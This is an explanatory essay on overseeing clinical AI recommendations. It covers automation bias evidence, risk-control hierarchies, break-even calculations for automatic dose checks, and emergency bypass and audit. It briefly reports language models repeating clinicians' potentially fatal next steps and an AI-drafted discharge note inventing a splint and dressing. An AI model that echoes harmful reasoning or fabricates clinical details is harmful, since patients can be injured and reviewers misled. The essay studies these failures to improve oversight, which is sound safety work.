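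Some studies found little automation bias. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading AI advice, and very few of the changes made a plan worse. One physician rejected a recommendation to start thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the patient needed it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs, while many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the effect may come from people who had no reason to review the advice properly.

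That explanation doesn't fit the trial in Pakistan or the one by Jabbour and colleagues, because both tested clinicians on medical decisions. But nobody's health depended on their answers either, and the software made far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. The error rate could bias the results in either direction. Participants who notice one bad suggestion may become suspicious of the rest, whereas a doctor who has approved 200 good doses in a row may have stopped checking.

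### How safety engineers rank controls

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider risk-reduction measures in a set order. Safe design comes first because it removes the hazard. Protective measures in the device or its manufacture come next, followed by safety information, such as warnings, and training where appropriate. For insulin, an order screen that prevents anyone from confusing units with milliliters would be safe design, a dose limit enforced at release would be a protective measure, and a message saying "high dose" would be a warning.

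A doctor's approval doesn't fit neatly into this ranking. The software that holds a medication order until she signs is a protective measure, but like a warning, it protects the patient from a wrong dose only if she notices the error. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to check whether a control creates new risks, as a dose ceiling does when it delays necessary insulin.

Chemical plant engineers quantify similar choices using layers of protection analysis. They estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose a valve sticks open once every ten years. If the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, an accident follows about once a century. Adding an automatic shutdown that fails one time in 100 reduces this to once in 10,000 years.

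The one-in-ten figure for the operator follows a common convention of crediting a person's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and less if the person has little time or the alarm is unclear. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, sets higher targets for automatic shutdowns. Its lowest safety integrity level requires reducing risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, the next by up to 1,000, and the third by up to 10,000.

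These figures don't transfer directly to a hospital, because a serious plant alarm may sound once a year while a doctor may review dozens of proposals in a shift. But they are still a reason not to assume that a human reviewer catches nearly every error. A reviewer who stops 80% of wrong recommendations reduces the risk fivefold, and one who stops half reduces it only twofold.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm and the automatic shutdown share a sensor, neither will respond when it breaks, so the plant effectively has one safeguard. The same applies to a doctor and a dose check that rely on the same wrong body weight.

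### What a check adds after the reviewer

In an invented example, a hospital's software makes 10,000 recommendations, and 200 (2%) are wrong. Reviewers approve all the correct ones and stop 80% of the wrong ones, leaving 40. An independent check then stops 90% of those 40, leaving four, but it also blocks 98 (1%) of the 9,800 correct recommendations.

The check prevents 36 errors but causes 98 delays, so it is worthwhile only if the average error does at least 98 ÷ 36, or about 2.7, times as much harm as the average delay. A tenfold insulin overdose is easily that much more harmful than one evening on the old dose, but a slightly early follow-up appointment is probably not that much more harmful than a clinic visit that the block has delayed.

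More generally, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong ones that reviewers miss, *d* the share of those missed errors that the check stops, and *b* the share of correct recommendations that it blocks. The break-even ratio is

(1 − *w*)*b* ÷ (*wmd*).

| Assumptions | Errors prevented | Correct actions blocked | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 36 | 98 | 2.7 |
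| Reviewers stop only 50% of errors | 90 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Only 0.2% of recommendations are wrong | 3.6 | 99.8 | 28 |
| Check blocks only 0.1% of correct recommendations | 36 | 9.8 | 0.27 |

A check can stop being worthwhile when the software improves. In the third row, the hospital would still see about 100 mistaken blocks but would prevent only three or four errors. The last row shows why a narrow rule is valuable. A dose ceiling that only a very unusual patient would exceed blocks few correct doses, so it can pass the test even if it catches fewer errors.

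In the original example, 98 of the 134 blocks, or nearly three in four, are mistaken. Clinicians who see that error rate will reasonably expect the next block to be wrong too, and may start looking for ways around it.

### When the check and the reviewer miss the same cases

A vendor would probably test its check on all 200 errors, including the 160 that reviewers would have stopped. If the check catches 90% of the 200, it misses 20. In the worst case, all 20 are among the 40 that reviewers miss, so the check prevents 20 errors instead of 36 and the break-even ratio rises to 4.9. A check that catches 80% of the 200 could catch only the 160 errors that reviewers would have stopped, in which case it would prevent no errors and still cause 98 delays. A hospital should therefore test a check on errors that its own reviewers approved.

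People and software can miss the same things. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 emergency department discharge notes drafted by a language model, which found six omissions. Six physicians had each written notes by hand for those six cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing details were minor, not critical to safety. But a physician who would not think to include a detail is unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it.

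Using one language model to check another has a similar weakness because the two may make correlated errors, as *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* notes. A model can also repeat the reviewer's mistakes. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave language models 61 published case records along with a clinician's reasoning and told them to do their own analysis. When that reasoning included harmful next steps, the models often repeated them. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

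A model that checks an order should therefore assess the patient before it receives the doctor's view. Its assessment then can't benefit from the doctor's reasoning, which is a drawback because a good clinician's reasoning improved the models' diagnoses, though partly because the models copied the clinician's answer. A check against a fixed dose ceiling avoids this tradeoff, since it only compares the ordered dose with the limit and the doctor's reasoning can't influence the result.

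The check can also change how the reviewer behaves. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on software that screens prescriptions, warns that pharmacists may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example stopped looking for errors because they relied on the check. A check that caught 90% of all errors would let 20 through, still fewer than the 40 that reviewers missed on their own. But one that caught 75% would let 50 through, so adding it would have made patients less safe.

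Jabbour and colleagues found that even hiding bad advice affects clinicians. One group used a version of their program that withheld unreliable predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you". These clinicians chose the right treatment 55% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the bad predictions and 62% for those without AI, though the difference from 62% was not statistically significant. Unlike those who saw the bad predictions, they gave no more unnecessary treatments than clinicians without AI, but they failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. A system that blocks a recommendation should therefore show what is still undecided, such as "no dose checked; evening insulin still needs a decision".

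### What clinicians see and where attention fails

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for leaving decisions to clinicians. In the study, 228 American critical care physicians chose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated every option. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose a best-rated treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed it.

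The physicians often improved poor advice by adjusting it, for example by accepting the recommended fluids but changing the drugs. A system that offered only "accept" and "reject" would have made this harder. An automatic rule would also have had little to enforce, because physicians without AI chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case and the experts rated up to four treatments equally good.

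Even in this experiment, the software misled some physicians. Those who saw its recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who didn't see it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Physicians without AI chose a best-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that physicians can do much better than the software they review, but not that they reliably notice when it is wrong.

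The case for automatic blocks is that attention fails in ways a hospital can predict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking AI suggestions for data labels corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A doctor who can approve a dose with one click but has to write a new order to refuse it is in the same position. Making refusal as easy as approval should help, but not when the doctor hasn't noticed the error.

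Individual reviewers also differ. When the six physicians in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* edited the AI drafts, one draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the false details, but the least experienced left them in. This is a single error, but in ordinary care a patient's note doesn't get six reviewers, so whether such an error is removed can depend on which physician reviews it.

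Clinicians also reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, they initially disagreed with the AI program in 499 assessments. They still disagreed in 104 of these after seeing its advice, and their diagnosis was correct in only 33 of the 104. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners looking for early cancer in the esophagus disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. These results don't support blocking, though they are sometimes taken as a reason to give software more authority, because a block that can stop a harmful drug still can't make a doctor order a treatment she has wrongly refused.

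A rule written in advance can catch the extra digit that a doctor overlooks when signing for 280 units, but it would do badly on the sepsis cases, where physicians had to weigh conflicting signs in one patient. For decisions in between, a hospital can draw the reviewer's attention to doubtful advice without blocking it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians who received ChatGPT's suggestions, half of them containing deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, yellow or green rating of each suggestion, based on three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

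### When to block automatically

An automatic block makes most sense when an irreversible error could kill or permanently injure someone. Surgery, blood thinners and withholding treatment can all be fatal, so severity alone doesn't justify a block. The hospital also needs a rule that separates wrong actions from right ones using data the system reliably has, such as "No evening dose above 100 units on this ward without a second approval" rather than "No unsuitable dose."

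Even a clear rule can have exceptions. A few people with severe insulin resistance need more than 200 units a day, so a ward that treats them needs a higher limit or a separate order form. Before switching on a limit, the hospital can run it silently for a few months and count how many past and current orders it would have blocked. Pharmacists can then review those orders to estimate *b* before any patient has to wait.

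If a machine acts within a second, as a radiation beam does, no reviewer can intervene in time, so the block has to be automatic. But if the patient will deteriorate within minutes without treatment, nobody may have time to correct a mistaken block. The decision therefore also depends on what happens while the action is blocked. Keeping a beam off for ten minutes is usually safe, but stopping a drug that supports blood pressure may not be.

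| Proposed action | Harm if wrong | Can a rule identify the error? | Harm from a mistaken block | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 units of evening insulin | Possibly fatal; nobody can remove the dose | Yes, for nearly every patient | Usually small if the old dose continues | Automatic block |
| Raising insulin from 20 to 24 units | Usually limited | No | Small | Doctor decides |
| Antibiotic for a patient on warfarin | Severe bleeding | Only partly, since some patients need both | Possibly serious | Hold, with a pharmacist available within minutes |
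| Higher dose of a blood-pressure drug in shock | Possibly fatal | Only for gross errors | Possibly fatal within minutes | Warning, with a hard limit far above normal doses |
| Repeat of a routine blood test | Small | Usually | Small | Block with an easy exception |

The judgments in the table are examples, and the right ones depend on the ward. The warfarin row reflects the delayed treatments in Philadelphia, and a hospital with no pharmacist at night might choose differently. Infusion pumps already combine two of these controls, warning at one dose and blocking at a higher one.

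Some places have no reviewer. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may classify chest X-rays without a trained reader present. Brown and Yamoah want patients to be able to have a person override the result. Holding every result for a distant radiologist could defeat the purpose of using the software, which is to make up for the shortage of radiologists. A more practical block would hold only the results that fail a clear check, such as those from X-rays too blurred to read, and send those patients for another test.

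### Emergency bypass and audit

Any automatic block on treatment needs an override, unless no patient could ever need the blocked action. Hospitals already have a similar override for confidential records. In an emergency, staff can "break the glass", which gives them access immediately and alerts someone to review the access afterwards.

The bypass should release one order for one patient and then expire. If it switches off dose checking for the whole ward, one patient's emergency leaves other patients unprotected. Similarly, under IEC 61511, chemical plant operators who bypass an automatic shutdown need other protective measures in place and a time limit on the bypass.

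Ideally, a second clinician confirms the bypass after seeing the dose and the reason for the block, not just a request to "approve". If nobody answers in the time the emergency allows, the doctor at the bedside should be able to proceed alone. One person can then override the block, which makes it a soft stop in an emergency, but otherwise a patient could die because a colleague didn't pick up the phone. An evening insulin dose can usually wait half an hour, so the hospital can require the second clinician's confirmation.

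A bypass that is too easy removes most of the benefit. Suppose clinicians in the example above bypass 95% of the 98 mistaken blocks and 30% of the 36 correct ones. About 93 patients get their treatment after a short delay and five wait longer, but 11 of the 36 errors go through. If clinicians bypass every block out of habit, all 36 errors go through. The doctor should therefore have to enter the dose again and pick a specific reason, which takes a few seconds and gives her another chance to see the extra zero. A fuller explanation can wait until the patient is stable.

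Someone uninvolved should review every bypass, preferably by the next day, and check the patient's record as well as the stated reason. A hospital that only counts bypasses can't tell whether its staff are careless or its rule is bad. If reviewers find that nine in ten bypasses of a rule were justified, the hospital should narrow the rule. If most of the unjustified ones happen at four in the morning, the hospital probably has a staffing problem.

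The audit also has to include the blocks that nobody bypassed. In some of those cases the patient needed the drug, and the doctor may have forgotten the order or been afraid of the review. If the hospital punishes people for reasonable bypasses, they will make fewer of them, and the blocks they leave in place will be counted as successful unless someone checks what happened to the patients.
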